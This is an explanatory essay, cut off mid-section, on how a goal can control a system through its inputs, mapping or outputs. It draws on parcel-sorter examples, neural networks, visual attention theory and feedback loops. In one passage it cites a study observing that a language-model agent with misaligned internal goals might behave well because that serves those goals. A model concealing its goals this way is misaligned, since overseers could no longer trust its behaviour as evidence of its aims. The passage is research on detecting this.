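# How a goal can control a processing system through its inputs, its outputs or its internal mapping

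## The three places where a goal can act on a processing system

A processing system is anything that turns inputs into outputs by a mapping, such as a visual pathway in the brain, a thermostat or a neural network. Many such systems treat the same input differently at different times because a further state, a higher-level goal, directs them. A person who looks for a red coat in a crowd and a minute later looks for the exit receives much the same light both times but processes it differently. Neuroscientists, control engineers, psychologists and machine learning researchers all study how goals direct systems, mostly under different names (attention, set point, task set and prompt, respectively). A common description makes their findings easier to compare.

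The processing system computes y = f(x), where x is the input, f the mapping and y the output. The higher-level goal is a variable g, held outside the system or above it in a hierarchy. When g changes, the system behaves differently. For now, "control" means only this dependence, although there are stricter definitions of what it takes for one part of a mind to control another.

Under input control, the goal selects or weights what the system processes but doesn't change the mapping. The output is y = f(A_g(x)), where x is the input, f is the mapping and A_g is the selection or weighting under goal g. Under mapping control, the goal selects or changes the knowledge that connects input to output, so y = f_g(x) and the system can apply a different rule to the same input. Under output control, the goal may restrict the allowed responses to a set Y_g, or it may set a target t_g, which is a state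 of affairs that the outputs must bring about. Because a target concerns the effect of the output, a system can meet it reliably only by taking the current state of affairs into account.

### A parcel sorter

A machine serves two conveyor belts, A and B. It reads each parcel's weight and two-digit postcode, then sends the parcel to one of three bins. By default it sorts by postcode: codes below 50 go to bin 1, codes of 50 and above go to bin 2, and bin 3 takes the overflow. The machine also stores a weight rule, which sends parcels below 5 kg to bin 1 and all others to bin 2. The bins start empty, and four parcels arrive one after another.

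| Parcel | Belt | Weight | Postcode | Default | Read belt A only | Bin 1 closed | Bin 2 must hold 10 kg | Sort by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 kg | 71 | bin 2 | bin 2 | bin 2 | bin 2 | bin 1 |
| 2 | B | 9 kg | 13 | bin 1 | not read | bin 3 | bin 2 | bin 2 |
| 3 | A | 6 kg | 24 | bin 1 | bin 1 | bin 3 | bin 1 | bin 2 |
| 4 | B | 3 kg | 38 | bin 1 | not read | bin 3 | bin 1 | bin 1 |

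Reading only belt A is input control. Parcels 1 and 3 go where they would have gone anyway, and parcels 2 and 4 stay on their belt. Closing bin 1 is output control by restriction. The postcode rule would still send parcels 2, 3 and 4 to bin 1, but that bin is now outside Y_g, so they go to overflow.

The demand that bin 2 hold at least 10 kg is output control by target. While the bin holds less than 10 kg, the sorter sends it the next parcel. Parcel 1 brings it to 2 kg and parcel 2 to 11 kg, after which the sorter goes by postcode again. If bin 2 had already held 9 kg, parcel 1 would have met the target and parcel 2 would have gone to bin 1. The same parcel under the same goal can therefore end up in different bins, depending on how much bin 2 already holds. Under the other goals in the table, the choice of bin depends only on the parcel.

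Sorting by weight is mapping control. Parcels 1, 2 and 3 all change bins. Parcel 4 is light and has a low postcode, so both rules send it to bin 1. Someone who tested the machine only with parcels like this could not tell which rule it was using.

### Why one behaviour fits several descriptions

This notation allows the same system to be described with its goal acting in different places. The expression f(A_g(x)) depends only on x and g, so one can define F_g(x) = f(A_g(x)) and call F_g the mapping. Input control then becomes mapping control, and no record of inputs and outputs could rule out the new description. Restriction can be redescribed in the same way (the closed bin becomes a clause in a longer sorting rule), and so can a target, if x includes the current contents of the bins. One can also do the reverse and treat g as part of a longer input (x, g) to a single mapping that never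 changes. Programmers routinely convert between these forms and call the technique currying.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Machine with Input* gives Ashby's 1961 definition of input in cybernetics, the early science of control and communication. Ashby defines the input as the part of the machine's state that "is regarded as under exterior control", so whoever describes the machine partly decides what counts as input.

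The channel through which a goal arrives does not determine where the goal acts. The textbook section *Hierarchical Control* describes a delivery robot built from layers of controllers, in which a layer takes commands from the layer above as input, along with its memory and readings from the layer below. The top layer looks up the coordinates of the next named place on its list and passes them to the middle layer with a limit of 200 steps. The middle layer steers towards the coordinates, turning left whenever the robot's whisker touches an obstacle. The coordinates enter this layer as an input but work as a target, because the layer compares them with the robot's position and stops only when the distance falls below a threshold or the steps run out.

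In neural networks the redescription takes one line of algebra. A hypernetwork is a network whose outputs serve as the weights of a second, primary network, which makes it a plain case of mapping control. *JEDI* (2026), a method for modelling recordings of brain activity, uses one to reconfigure a recurrent network according to a context, such as the task or the individual trial. A common alternative is to keep the weights fixed and attach a code z to the input. Sitzmann, Chan, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *MetaSDF*, a paper on networks that represent shapes, show that attaching a code is a special case of using a hypernetwork. Before its nonlinearity, a layer that receives x and z joined together computes

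W·(x‖z) + b = W₁·x + (W₂·z + b),

where W₁ and W₂ are the parts of W that multiply x and z. The bracket does not contain x. It is a bias that depends on the code, which is what a one-layer hypernetwork would supply if it set the biases of the primary network and nothing else.

Networks that compute the same function can still need very different numbers of parameters. *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks* (Galanti and Wolf, 2020) compares networks that take an encoding of the goal as an extra input with primary networks whose weights are generated from the goal by a hypernetwork. It starts from the bound that a network needs on the order of ε^(−n/r) parameters to approximate any function of n inputs with r bounded derivatives to within an error ε. Suppose there are two ordinary inputs and two numbers that specify the goal, with r = 1 and ε = 0.1. Leaving constants aside, a network for one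 fixed goal needs about 100 parameters, and a network that must handle all four numbers needs about 10,000. Galanti and Wolf prove, under some technical assumptions, that the primary network can be as small as a network for one fixed goal, whereas a network that receives the goal as an input must be significantly larger. However, the hypernetwork itself may be very large, and reducing the total number of parameters requires further assumptions about the function.

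### Telling the mechanisms apart

Input, mapping and output control therefore differ in mechanism, that is, in which part of the system changes when g changes. Mark Xu's *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021) makes a similar distinction for goals in general. A system is goal-directed in the behavioural sense to the extent that assuming a goal helps to predict what it does. It is goal-directed in the mechanistic sense if one can separate it into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues the goal.

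Xu's analogy comes from automata, abstract machines that read a string symbol by symbol and accept or reject it. A deterministic automaton has one next state for each symbol. A nondeterministic automaton may have several, and it accepts a string if any of the possible paths ends in an accepting state. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts exactly the same strings, so it is impossible to tell from inputs and outputs alone which kind is inside. However, the deterministic equivalent can need many more states. To accept strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1, a nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states and a deterministic one needs 1,024. Xu therefore calls a machine behaviourally nondeterministic if the nondeterministic description of its behaviour is the simpler one, and mechanistically nondeterministic if its internal transitions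 are nondeterministic. A deterministic machine that emulates a nondeterministic one is then nondeterministic in behaviour and deterministic in mechanism.

Two parcel sorters can differ in the same way. Each receives a weight signal, w − 5, and a postcode signal, (p − 50)/10, where w is the weight in kilograms and p is the postcode. In a rule-switching sorter, the goal determines which rule is applied, and each rule uses only one signal. The parcel goes to bin 1 if that signal is below zero and to bin 2 otherwise. In a gated sorter, the goal reduces the irrelevant signal to a tenth of its strength, and a fixed circuit then adds the two signals and applies the same cut-off to the sum. For parcel 3 under the weight goal, the gated sorter adds 1 and −0.26 and sends the parcel to bin 2, as the rule-switching sorter does. The two sorters agree on all four parcels under either goal.

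New inputs can distinguish the rule-switching sorter from the gated sorter. A parcel of 4.8 kg with postcode 99 gives a weight signal of −0.2 and a postcode signal of 4.9. Under the weight goal, the rule-switching sorter sends the parcel to bin 1. The gated sorter adds −0.2 and 0.49, a tenth of the postcode signal, and sends the parcel to bin 2.

Intervening on a part also distinguishes the gated sorter from the rule-switching sorter. We can sort parcel 3 under the weight goal again, but force the postcode signal entering the sorting circuit to −2.6, the value it would have under the postcode goal. The gated sorter now adds 1 and −2.6 and switches to bin 1. In the rule-switching sorter, the signal was already −2.6, so the parcel still goes to bin 2.

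Researchers who study the internals of neural networks use a similar test called the interchange intervention. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that they take a representation the network formed for one input and swap it in while the network processes another. If the network and a proposed algorithm respond the same way to matching swaps, that is evidence that the network implements the algorithm, and the proportion of swaps on which they agree measures how well the algorithm fits. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a formal theory of such swaps, including swaps of quantities that a network spreads over several units. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) first requires a candidate algorithm to produce the right output in normal operation, and then also requires it to yield definite results when one of its internal values comes from a different run.

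Xu uses a maze-solver to show how behaviour can conceal mechanism, since it might rely on good heuristics or on a systematic search. A reader replied beneath Xu's post that these two solvers would behave alike only in the mazes used to train and test them, and that if two mechanisms did agree in all situations, the internal difference would be irrelevant. The first point is right, and it is the reason for testing with new inputs. The second seems too strong where control is concerned. A designer could make the two sorters agree on every possible parcel by having the gate close completely, but they would still fail differently if the gate jammed. A counter that logged parcels by region from the signal behind the gate would also receive nothing whenever the goal was to sort by weight.

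Agents built on language models present further reasons to look past behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal, much as a sorter with a broken scale would seem to have no goal concerning weight. A system with misaligned internal goals might also behave well because doing so served those goals. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with probes of the agent's internal representations.

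Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that looking inside a system resolves the matter. They argue that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible, and that any such measure indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. One difficulty they raise is granularity. A mouse that runs towards cheese may be after this piece, any piece, or relief from hunger, and both behavioural and mechanistic methods need someone to specify the candidate goals in advance. Finding where a goal acts is easier than measuring goal-directedness, because an experimenter who sets g already knows what differs between two runs and only has to trace its effects. Part of their objection still applies, because whether a goal controls the input or the mapping depends on where one draws the system's boundary. In the gated sorter, the goal changes the mapping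 f if the gate is counted as part of the system, and controls the input if it is not.

### Goals in human and animal learning

Molinaro and Collins (2023) make a similar division in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, a review of other researchers' experiments, mostly on people but some on monkeys and mice. They start with three terms from reinforcement learning, the theory of how agents learn from reward: states (the features of its surroundings that an agent is currently considering), actions and rewards. Researchers who model learning usually take all three as given, but Molinaro and Collins argue that each depends on the agent's goal. They give the example of two skiers who have much the same view of a slope, one trying to find a friend and the other trying to win a slalom race. The skiers pick out different features of the scene, consider different movements and find different outcomes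 rewarding.

The evidence on states includes a brain-imaging study in which people imagined using objects either to anchor a boat or to start a fire. Responses in several cortical areas depended more on how useful an object was for the current goal than on what the object was. On actions, Molinaro and Collins cite an experiment in which people were told to reach one of two equally distant targets on a grid as fast as possible. When a disruption left them closer to the other target, they typically kept to their original plan, although switching would have been quicker. On rewards, Molinaro and Collins report that marathon runners' satisfaction depends on the finishing time they had set themselves. They also report that people decide faster among high-value items than among low-value ones when asked for the best item, but more slowly when asked for the worst.

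Goal-dependent states correspond fairly well to input control, and goal-dependent actions to output control by restriction, since in both schemes the goal narrows the set of possible responses. The match is looser for rewards. Molinaro and Collins define a reward as a signal that measures performance with respect to the current goal, which resembles the comparison between a target and the present situation. In a learning agent, however, much of that signal's effect is on how the agent acts the next time. The sorter's 10 kg target determines where the present parcel goes, and the sorter learns nothing from it.

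The bigger difference is that Molinaro and Collins's scheme has no separate place for mapping control. This matters for one of the studies they cite, in which monkeys learned to judge either the colour or the motion of dots on a screen, depending on a cue. Neural responses in the prefrontal cortex to the same dots varied with the task, which Molinaro and Collins count as an effect of goals on states. The cue might have filtered out the irrelevant feature before it reached the prefrontal cortex, as in the gated sorter. But both features might instead have arrived at full strength and been processed by a different rule for each task, which would also have made the responses vary. To tell which happened, experimenters have to find out whether the irrelevant feature is still present in the circuit that makes the choice.

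## Visual attention: choosing which inputs are processed

The British psychologist Donald Broadbent drew an early version of the three-way distinction in his book *Decision and Stress* (1971), calling the three processes filtering, pigeonholing and categorising. Filtering is input control, which selects by a feature of the input, as when a listener follows whatever arrives at the left ear. Pigeonholing is a mild form of output control, since it favours certain answers by requiring less evidence for them but doesn't forbid any. Categorising is mapping control, which changes the rule that leads from evidence to answer.

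Broadbent had begun with filtering alone. The obituary *Donald E. Broadbent (1926-1993)* (Craik and Baddeley, 1995) describes his 1958 model, in which the filter was an all-or-none switch that a listener could tune to a physically defined source. In 1960, Gray and Wedderburn played different messages to a listener's two ears and switched the meaning from one ear to the other. The listener's attention switched too, so some part of the system must have analysed the unattended message before the listener selected it. Broadbent accepted this and added pigeonholing, which lets a currently relevant category become active on weak evidence, even from a source that the filter has turned down.

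According to Craik and Baddeley, Broadbent measured filtering by d′ and pigeonholing by β, two quantities from signal detection theory. The first, d′, is the distance between the evidence a signal typically produces and the evidence noise alone produces. The second, β, reflects how much evidence an observer demands before reporting a signal. Someone who filters well hears the selected voice more clearly, which raises d′. Someone expecting to hear her name has a low β, so she notices it more often but also "hears" it more often when nobody has said it.

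### Bundesen's two equations

Claus Bundesen's Theory of Visual Attention (1990) puts filtering and pigeonholing into mathematical form. Objects in view compete to enter visual short-term memory, a store that usually has room for three or four of them. An object enters when the visual system recognises it as having some feature, for example as being red or being the letter A. As *Clinical TVA-based studies*, a review of the theory's medical uses, explains, the visual system processes all the objects independently and at the same time, but not equally fast. The rate at which it recognises object x as having feature i is

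v(x,i) = η(x,i) · β_i · w_x / Σ_z w_z.

Here η(x,i) is the strength of the sensory evidence that x has feature i. It depends on how well x matches a stored template for that feature. The factor β_i is the viewer's bias in favour of reporting feature i. (It works in the opposite direction to Broadbent's β, because a high value makes the report more likely.) The attentional weight of the object is w_x, and Σ_z w_z is the sum of the weights of all objects z in view, so the fraction is the share of attention that x receives. A second equation gives the weight:

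w_x = Σ_j η(x,j) · π_j.

The sum is over features j, and π_j is the pertinence of feature j, which is how important it currently is to attend to objects with that feature. A person looking for a red coat gives red a high pertinence.

The goal sets π and β, whereas η depends on the display and on what the viewer has already learned. Pertinence affects the rate only through an object's weight, which scales the rate of every recognition of that object by the same factor. If π_red rises, the viewer recognises a red object's shape and size faster, as well as its colour, so π is a means of input control. The bias β_i multiplies the rate of one answer for all objects, without changing how attention is divided between them. When β_i = 0, that answer never occurs, which is output control by restriction.

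Experimenters can use these patterns to tell π and β apart, even though both change how often people report something. A change in π should affect all the features of some objects, while a change in β should affect only certain features, whichever object they belong to. Bundesen and two colleagues later proposed that the brain also implements the two differently. In their account, filtering changes the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex (the parts of the scene to which the cells respond) so that more cells process the important objects. Pigeonholing changes the gain, or amplification, of cells that code for a particular feature by multiplying their activity.

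### A red letter and a blue letter

Suppose that a display contains one red and one blue letter, and that the task is to name the red one. Let π_red = 1 and π_blue = 0.1, with all other pertinences at zero. The evidence for each letter's own colour is η = 1, and there is no evidence for the other colour. The evidence for each letter's identity is η = 40 per second, and the bias towards naming letters is β_letter = 0.9. The weights are then 1 for the red letter and 0.1 for the blue one, which gives these rates:

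v(red letter, identity) = 40 × 0.9 × 1/1.1 ≈ 32.7 per second

v(blue letter, identity) = 40 × 0.9 × 0.1/1.1 ≈ 3.3 per second

If recognition times follow an exponential distribution, the chance of recognising a letter within t seconds is 1 − e^(−vt). After 50 milliseconds it is about 81% for the red letter and 15% for the blue one.

If the goal changes to "name the colour" and β_letter falls to 0.1, the rates for letter identity drop to about 3.6 and 0.4 per second, and the chances after 50 milliseconds to 17% and 2%. The weights stay the same, so the viewer still processes the red letter ten times as fast as the blue one.

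| Setting | Red letter's share of attention | Red letter's identity, per second | Blue letter's identity, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_blue = 0.1, β_letter = 0.9 | 91% | 32.7 | 3.3 |
| π_blue = 0.1, β_letter = 0.1 | 91% | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| π_blue = 1, β_letter = 0.9 | 50% | 18 | 18 |

Raising π_blue shifts processing from one letter to the other while the total rate stays at 36 per second. Lowering β_letter reduces the total rate to 4 per second without changing the share each letter receives.

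A low β_letter suppresses letter names, but producing colour names requires a higher β_colour. Suppose the evidence for each letter's own colour is also 40 per second. This multiplies both weights by 40, so the shares stay the same. Raising β_colour from 0.1 to 0.9 then raises the rate of recognising the red letter as red from 3.6 to 32.7 per second. The viewer would still mostly answer "red", because π still favours the red letter. To name both colours equally well, she would also need to raise π_blue.

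The goal sets the weights, but an object's share of processing also depends on what else is in view, so each target gets less in a crowded scene. A second red letter would lower the first one's rate from 32.7 to 17.1 per second, while a second blue letter would lower it only to 30. *Attention as a Unitary Concept* (2020) points out that distractors that could be targets also get some weight, so they delay the target's entry into memory and slow down search.

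Search can also combine filtering and pigeonholing. *Competing Distractors Facilitate Visual Search in Heterogeneous Displays* (2016) considers this combination as an explanation for the surprising finding that nearly horizontal distractors that were not red made search easier. People may have filtered for red items and favoured the category "horizontal". More distractors of other colours would then have left fewer red items to examine, and people could have quickly rejected any of these distractors they selected by mistake.

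Nothing in the two equations corresponds to categorising, because the goal cannot change the templates or the evidence η. Logan and Gordon, in *Executive control of visual attention in dual-task situations*, therefore combine Bundesen's theory with a model of how people choose a response by comparing what they see with stored examples. In the combined theory, a task set is a list of parameter values for both models that is sufficient to perform a task, and people switch tasks by changing these values. Experiments on conflicting rules, such as naming the ink colour of a printed word, deal more directly with how a goal determines which mapping is used.

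### Reporting digits among letters

Shibuya and Bundesen had already tested the idea of a race in *Visual selection from multielement displays* (1988). People saw a circle of digits and letters for 10 to 200 milliseconds before a patterned mask replaced it, and they reported the digits. The displays held 2, 4 or 6 digits and 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 letters. A model with four parameters accurately predicted the hundreds of data points for each person.

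The estimated total processing capacity, C, was 45 items per second, and short-term memory held K = 3.5 items. Exposures of up to t₀ = 18 milliseconds had no effect. The fourth parameter, α, measures selectivity as the capacity a distractor receives divided by the capacity a target receives. It was 0.48, compared with 0.1 in the example of the red and blue letters.

These values let us calculate how much the letters impair recognition of the digits. With two digits and no letters, each digit is processed at a rate of 22.5 items per second. Adding four letters reduces this to 45/(2 + 4 × 0.48), or about 11.5. At an exposure of 100 milliseconds, of which 82 are effective, the chance of recognising a given digit falls from about 84% to 61%, and slightly further because letters sometimes fill the memory store. If people could ignore the letters completely, α would be zero and adding letters would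 not affect recognition of the digits.

An α of 0.48 is therefore evidence of weak input control. Daniel Kahneman wrote in *Attention and Effort* (1973) that it is almost impossible to read only the digits from a briefly shown mixture of digits and letters. He thought the digits failed to form a visual group, and he contrasted them with items printed in red, which people can select. The later estimate suggests he overstated the difficulty, though not by much. Goal-directed selection apparently works well only with features that the visual system extracts easily.

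Since everyone had the same instruction, to report digits, the experiment provides little evidence about β. An older experiment by Eriksen and Collins, which Kahneman describes, provides more. People watched the digits 1 to 9 in rapid succession and judged whether one was missing. They were usually right even at 50 milliseconds per digit when they knew in advance which digit might be missing, but needed at least 200 milliseconds per digit for perfect performance when they learned this only afterwards. In Bundesen's terms, advance knowledge could have raised the bias for one digit. Kahneman explained the result as selection of the input, because the target seemed to stand out from the other digits. The two accounts are hard to separate here, since the feature that made an item relevant was also the answer people had to give.

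Input control also takes time. Kahneman reports an experiment by Averbach and Coriell in which a cue showed people where the target would appear in a crowded display. The cue was fully effective only if it came at least 100 to 200 milliseconds before the display. During that interval, a person may already have a new goal while their visual system still selects inputs according to the old one.

### When irrelevant objects capture attention

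The main failure of input control is attentional capture, in which an object draws attention although it is irrelevant to the person's goal. Kahneman attributed selection partly to momentary intentions and partly to enduring dispositions, which favour moving, warm-coloured or novel things whatever the person intends. In *The Meaning of Attention Control*, Oberauer (2024) writes that objects attract attention when they are salient or when they match the person's attentional control settings. Salient objects contrast sharply with their surroundings, like a red apple among green ones. Attentional control settings are a representation of the features that are important to the person.

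Psychologists have argued since the early 1990s about whether salience alone is enough to capture attention. Jan Theeuwes found that when people searched for a uniquely shaped item, a distractor in a unique colour slowed them down, although colour was never relevant. He concluded that the most salient item captures attention regardless of the goal. Charles Folk and colleagues showed people an irrelevant cue just before the target. A cue with a distinctive colour drew attention when people were looking for a colour, but not when they were looking for an item that appeared suddenly. On this view, capture depends on the goal, and the right goal should prevent it. Bacon and Egeth then pointed out that Theeuwes's participants could have been looking for anything that stood out, since the target did. When the display forced people to look for a specific shape, the uniquely coloured distractor no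 longer slowed them.

Bundesen's weights help show what the two sides disagree about. Salience might add a fixed amount to an object's weight, whatever the goal. If a flash adds 1 to the weight of the blue letter in the example, the blue letter's rate rises from 3.3 to 18.9 per second and the red letter's falls to 17.1. Setting π_blue to zero would barely lower the blue letter's rate, because the added weight would remain. Salience might instead multiply the weight set by the goal. If it multiplies the blue letter's weight by 5, the rates become 12 for the blue letter and 24 for the red, and with π_blue at zero the flash has no effect.

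The original weight equation adds up the contributions of all features, but measurements fit multiplication better. In one experiment, people reported letters shown among digits, and some displays contained an item in an odd colour. They reported an odd-coloured letter more often, and an odd-coloured digit interfered more, as if the odd colour had multiplied both weights by the same factor. A later experiment with ten volunteers, who completed 1,920 trials each, found the same pattern for location. Everyone gave some locations more weight than others, although location was irrelevant to the task. A digit's weight was roughly a constant fraction of a letter's weight at the same location, whereas an additive equation predicts a constant difference. Bundesen and his co-workers have therefore proposed calculating the weight by multiplying a spatial part, which includes local contrast, by a part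 for all other features.

If salience multiplies pertinence, a goal could in principle shut out a salient object by giving its other features no pertinence. In these experiments, however, digits kept some weight even when people tried to ignore them, so salience could still increase that weight. The product also assumes that people attach little pertinence to contrast itself. People who look for whatever stands out violate this assumption, and Bacon and Egeth explained Theeuwes's result by proposing that his participants searched this way. In 2021, Luck, Folk, Theeuwes and other participants in the dispute wrote a joint review that described evidence for an intermediate position, in which salient objects automatically produce a signal that competes for attention, but people can sometimes suppress it before it captures their attention. Goals can therefore prevent some capture, but having the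 right goal does not guarantee that an irrelevant input will have no influence.

The goal itself can also cause distraction. In one version of the flanker task, which Oberauer describes, people press one button if the middle letter of a row is A or U and another if it is M or H. They respond more slowly to MAM than to UAU. The outer letters interfere only because the task has made them relevant and attached responses to them. Earlier goals can still cause distraction after a new goal replaces them. Objects that have been search targets for thousands of trials become powerful distractors when the task changes. A standing goal can have a similar effect, as when an incoming message distracts a writer who wants to keep up with messages.

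### Guidance and the meaning of attention control

The flanker task also shows why defining control as dependence on a goal is too loose. The influence of the outer letters depends on the goal, but people do not intend to process them. Oberauer adopts a stricter definition, under which a mental process is controlled only if the person intends it to happen at that time. This implies that attention can be neither controlled nor distracted while a person is still deciding what to do. It also implies that someone who gives in to cake while on a diet may have perfect control of attention, because her attention serves her current goal even though that goal conflicts with her long-term one.

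The philosopher Denis Buehler asks what makes such control the person's own doing. In *Explicating agency*, he starts from a weakness of the most influential theory of action, which holds that an action is an event with the right kind of mental cause, such as an intention. A climber might intend to let go of the rope holding his partner, become so nervous at the thought that his grip loosens, and drop his partner by accident. His intention caused the fall, but he did not perform an action. Following Harry Frankfurt, Buehler argues that a theory of action must explain how an agent guides an action while it is under way, not just what caused it.

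Buehler's example of guidance is a birdwatcher looking for a robin. She keeps a rough image of the bird in mind, scans the treetops, rejects an oddly shaped leaf and avoids places she has already searched. If a loud bang makes her turn, her attention shifts but she does not guide the shift. Buehler claims that people have a primitive capacity to guide shifts of visual attention, and that exercising it is a basic form of mental action. On his account, compensating for a distraction is part of the birdwatcher's search, not a separate act. She also does not need a further desire to act on her reasons, which some rival theories require.

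Buehler further argues that the brain's executive system constitutes this capacity. He describes the system as regulating perception, memory and movement by switching between tasks, maintaining information, allocating resources and inhibiting distractions. His evidence is that it operates when people guide their attention and not when something captures it. He recognises that this correlation does not establish his claim, and he offers a separate philosophical argument for it. He also limits the claim to actual human beings and to visual attention. The flanker task seems a difficult case for his contrast between guided and captured attention, because the executive system sets up the task that allows the outer letters to interfere.

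Oberauer has a different worry about explanations that divide an executive into parts. Psychologists introduced functions such as inhibition and coordination to avoid imagining a little person in control inside the head. Oberauer replies that this merely creates "a troupe of homunculi", one for each function. He prefers computational models in which control consists of biasing the selection of representations, and he notes that attention is not an agent in any of them. One of these models, Logan and Gordon's theory, replaces the little person with a set of parameters, although something still has to choose their values. Buehler could answer that he relies on functions that psychologists have characterised through experiments, but naming a function does not explain how it works.

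Oberauer mainly criticises the claim that "attention control" is an ability that varies between people and explains differences in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He finds the concept too imprecise to test this claim. Some definitions treat attention as what a person controls, and others as what controls thought and action. He keeps the term, arguing that both meanings, once made precise, refer to largely the same mechanisms. He defines the ability as prioritising the mental representations relevant to one's current goal.

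This definition is still broad, because Oberauer's task set covers all three places where a goal can act: what to focus on, which responses are eligible and how situations map to responses. By contrast, *Multi‐target attention and visual short‐term memory capacity are closely linked* (2019), a study of the brain areas involved in attending to several objects, uses "top-down control" to mean only α. A low α means that a person gives distractors little processing compared with targets. It does not measure how well that person can hold back a habitual answer or switch to a new rule.

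## Feedback control: setting the target a lower system must reach

Attention selects which objects a person processes, but not what the person should achieve by acting on them. A goal can set this target, as the demand for 10 kg in bin 2 did for the parcel sorter. Systems that reliably reach such targets usually use feedback. They measure the current state, compare it with the target and act on the difference.

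### How a feedback loop works

A thermostat that controls a heater is a simple feedback loop. Its perception, p, is the thermometer reading, its reference value, r, is the temperature set on the dial, and the error is r − p. The loop multiplies the error by its gain, G, to get the output, o, which is the number of degrees by which the heater warms the room. The room's temperature also depends on a disturbance, d, which here is the outdoor temperature, since an unheated room would end up as cold as the air outside. The thermometer reads the combined result, and the cycle repeats.

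Once the loop has settled, two equations hold at the same time:

o = G(r − p)

p = o + d

Substituting the first equation into the second gives p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G). With G = 50, r = 20 and d = −5, the room settles at 995/51, or about 19.5 degrees, and the heater adds about 24.5 degrees. The next table compares this loop with weaker and stronger ones, and with a heater that always adds 20 degrees.

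| Controller | Room when it is −5 outside | Room when it is 5 outside |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output of 20 | 15 | 25 |
| Feedback, G = 5 | 15.8 | 17.5 |
| Feedback, G = 50 | 19.5 | 19.7 |
| Feedback, G = 500 | 19.95 | 19.97 |

The fixed output is right only when it is exactly 0 degrees outside. To do better without feedback, whoever sets the heater's output would have to know the outdoor temperature and calculate the output to match. Someone who sets the dial doesn't need to know the outdoor temperature or the output, which is the main advantage of controlling a system by its target.

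The room never quite reaches 20 degrees, because this heater produces no output when the error is zero. Many controllers avoid the shortfall by adding up the error over time, so that the output keeps rising until the error is gone. A higher gain also reduces the shortfall, but it can make the loop unstable. Suppose the heater is off, the room is at −5 degrees, and the controller recalculates its output once a minute. The error is 25, so the output jumps to 1,250, which heats the room to 1,245 degrees. A minute later the error is −1,225, so the output drops to −61,250.

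The remedy is to slow the output down. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, analyses what happens when the output moves only a fraction K of the way towards its newly calculated value at each step. For a loop like this one, the best fraction is 1/(1 + G). With G = 50, that takes the output from 0 to 24.5 in a single step, where it should settle. At twice that fraction the temperature swings back and forth forever, and at any larger fraction the swings grow.

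Even a stable loop can only be as accurate as its sensor. If the thermometer reads 3 degrees too high, the loop holds the reading at about 19.6 while the room is at 16.6. Raising the gain to 500 brings the reading closer to 20 but leaves the room at just under 17.

### Powers's hierarchy of loops

William Powers, an engineer who turned to psychology, argued that people and animals are built largely out of such loops. According to his perceptual control theory, behaviour is whatever an organism has to do to keep its perceptions at their reference values. Powers (2009), in *PCT in 11 Steps*, gives the example of a driver in a crosswind. In a closed car she cannot feel the wind, only its effect on the car's position, and her steering prevents most of that effect. She compares her view through the windscreen with a reference image of how the road should look and steers until they match.

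When the driver reaches her exit, she steers out of the lane she has held for miles. A higher loop, which compares where she is with where she wants to go, has changed the reference image to that of a car curving onto the ramp, so the loop that kept her in lane does not counteract the turn. In Powers's words, the higher system acts on the lower one by "showing it what to perceive". It never commands a movement of the wheel. The steering loop in turn sets the reference for the loops that control the arms, and so on down to the lowest loops, which set the tension of individual muscles.

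A second loop can set the thermostat's target. Suppose a woman sits by a draughty window, where it feels 2 degrees colder than the thermometer reads. She wants it to feel like 20, so she sets the dial to 50 times the difference between 20 and the temperature she feels. When it is −5 outside, the dial settles at 22.1, the room at 21.6 and the felt temperature at 19.6. If the outdoor temperature then drops to −15, the heater's output rises by 10 degrees, but the dial moves by only 0.2 and the felt temperature by less than 0.01. The lower loop compensates for the weather, leaving the higher loop to correct for the draught, which the thermometer cannot detect.

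In the terms introduced earlier, setting a reference value is output control by target. Powers often said that control systems control their input and not their output, but he meant that a loop stabilises what it senses, while its output varies as much as the disturbances require.

Powers also complained that a well-known diagram by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, labels the reference value "input". Engineers draw it that way because a machine's user sets its reference value from outside. Psychologists took the label to mean a sensory stimulus and so, in Powers's view, overlooked that organisms set their own reference values. An experimenter who wants a volunteer to hold a pointer somewhere else cannot set the volunteer's reference value directly and can only ask. If the volunteer agrees but aims slightly to one side, the experimenter will see a persistent error that the volunteer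 does not.

### Layers that pass commands down and reports up

The delivery robot in *Hierarchical Control* similarly splits the work between a layer that picks each destination and a layer that steers there. The textbook recommends layers because a single reasoning system that received a full description of the world and issued every command would be too slow to react to obstacles. Each layer treats everything below it as a "virtual body" that accepts commands and returns percepts. It has separate functions for updating its memory, commanding the layer below and reporting to the layer above, each of which may involve arbitrary computation.

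This adds several things to Powers's scheme. A command can include more than a reference value, as when the robot's middle layer also receives a time limit. A layer can store a plan and carry it out in order, and it can report to the layer above whether it succeeded. The layer above can then detect that a target was unreachable without needing the reason. These reports help only if the layer above acts on them and if "arrived" means what the designer intended. In the textbook's code, the top layer moves on to the next place whether the robot has arrived or run out of time, so it silently drops any place the robot fails to reach. The coordinates of each place are also fixed, so if someone moves the storage room, the robot will go to its old position and report that it has arrived.

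Layers also need to work at different speeds. *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (Albus, 1991) describes a hierarchy with a feedback loop at every level. Each level responds about ten times more slowly than the one below, and its goals are about ten times broader and its plans reach about ten times further ahead. If the woman by the window adjusted the dial every second, she would keep reacting to a room that had not yet warmed up and overshoot.

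Some layered robots don't work by setting targets. In the subsumption architecture, which Rodney Brooks developed in the 1980s, a higher layer can suppress a lower layer's signals and take over its job. The higher layer must then handle whatever the lower one was handling, whereas a higher layer that only changes targets keeps using the skills of the layers below. Setting a target is riskier when the subsystem makes its own plans for reaching it than when it follows a simple steering rule, as the robot's middle layer does.

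### Two loops that control the same variable

A target stops working well when another loop has a different target for the same variable. Suppose a room contains two heat pumps, each of which can heat or cool. Both have a gain of 50, but one has a reference value of 20 and the other of 24. It is 0 degrees outside, so the temperature is the sum of the two outputs:

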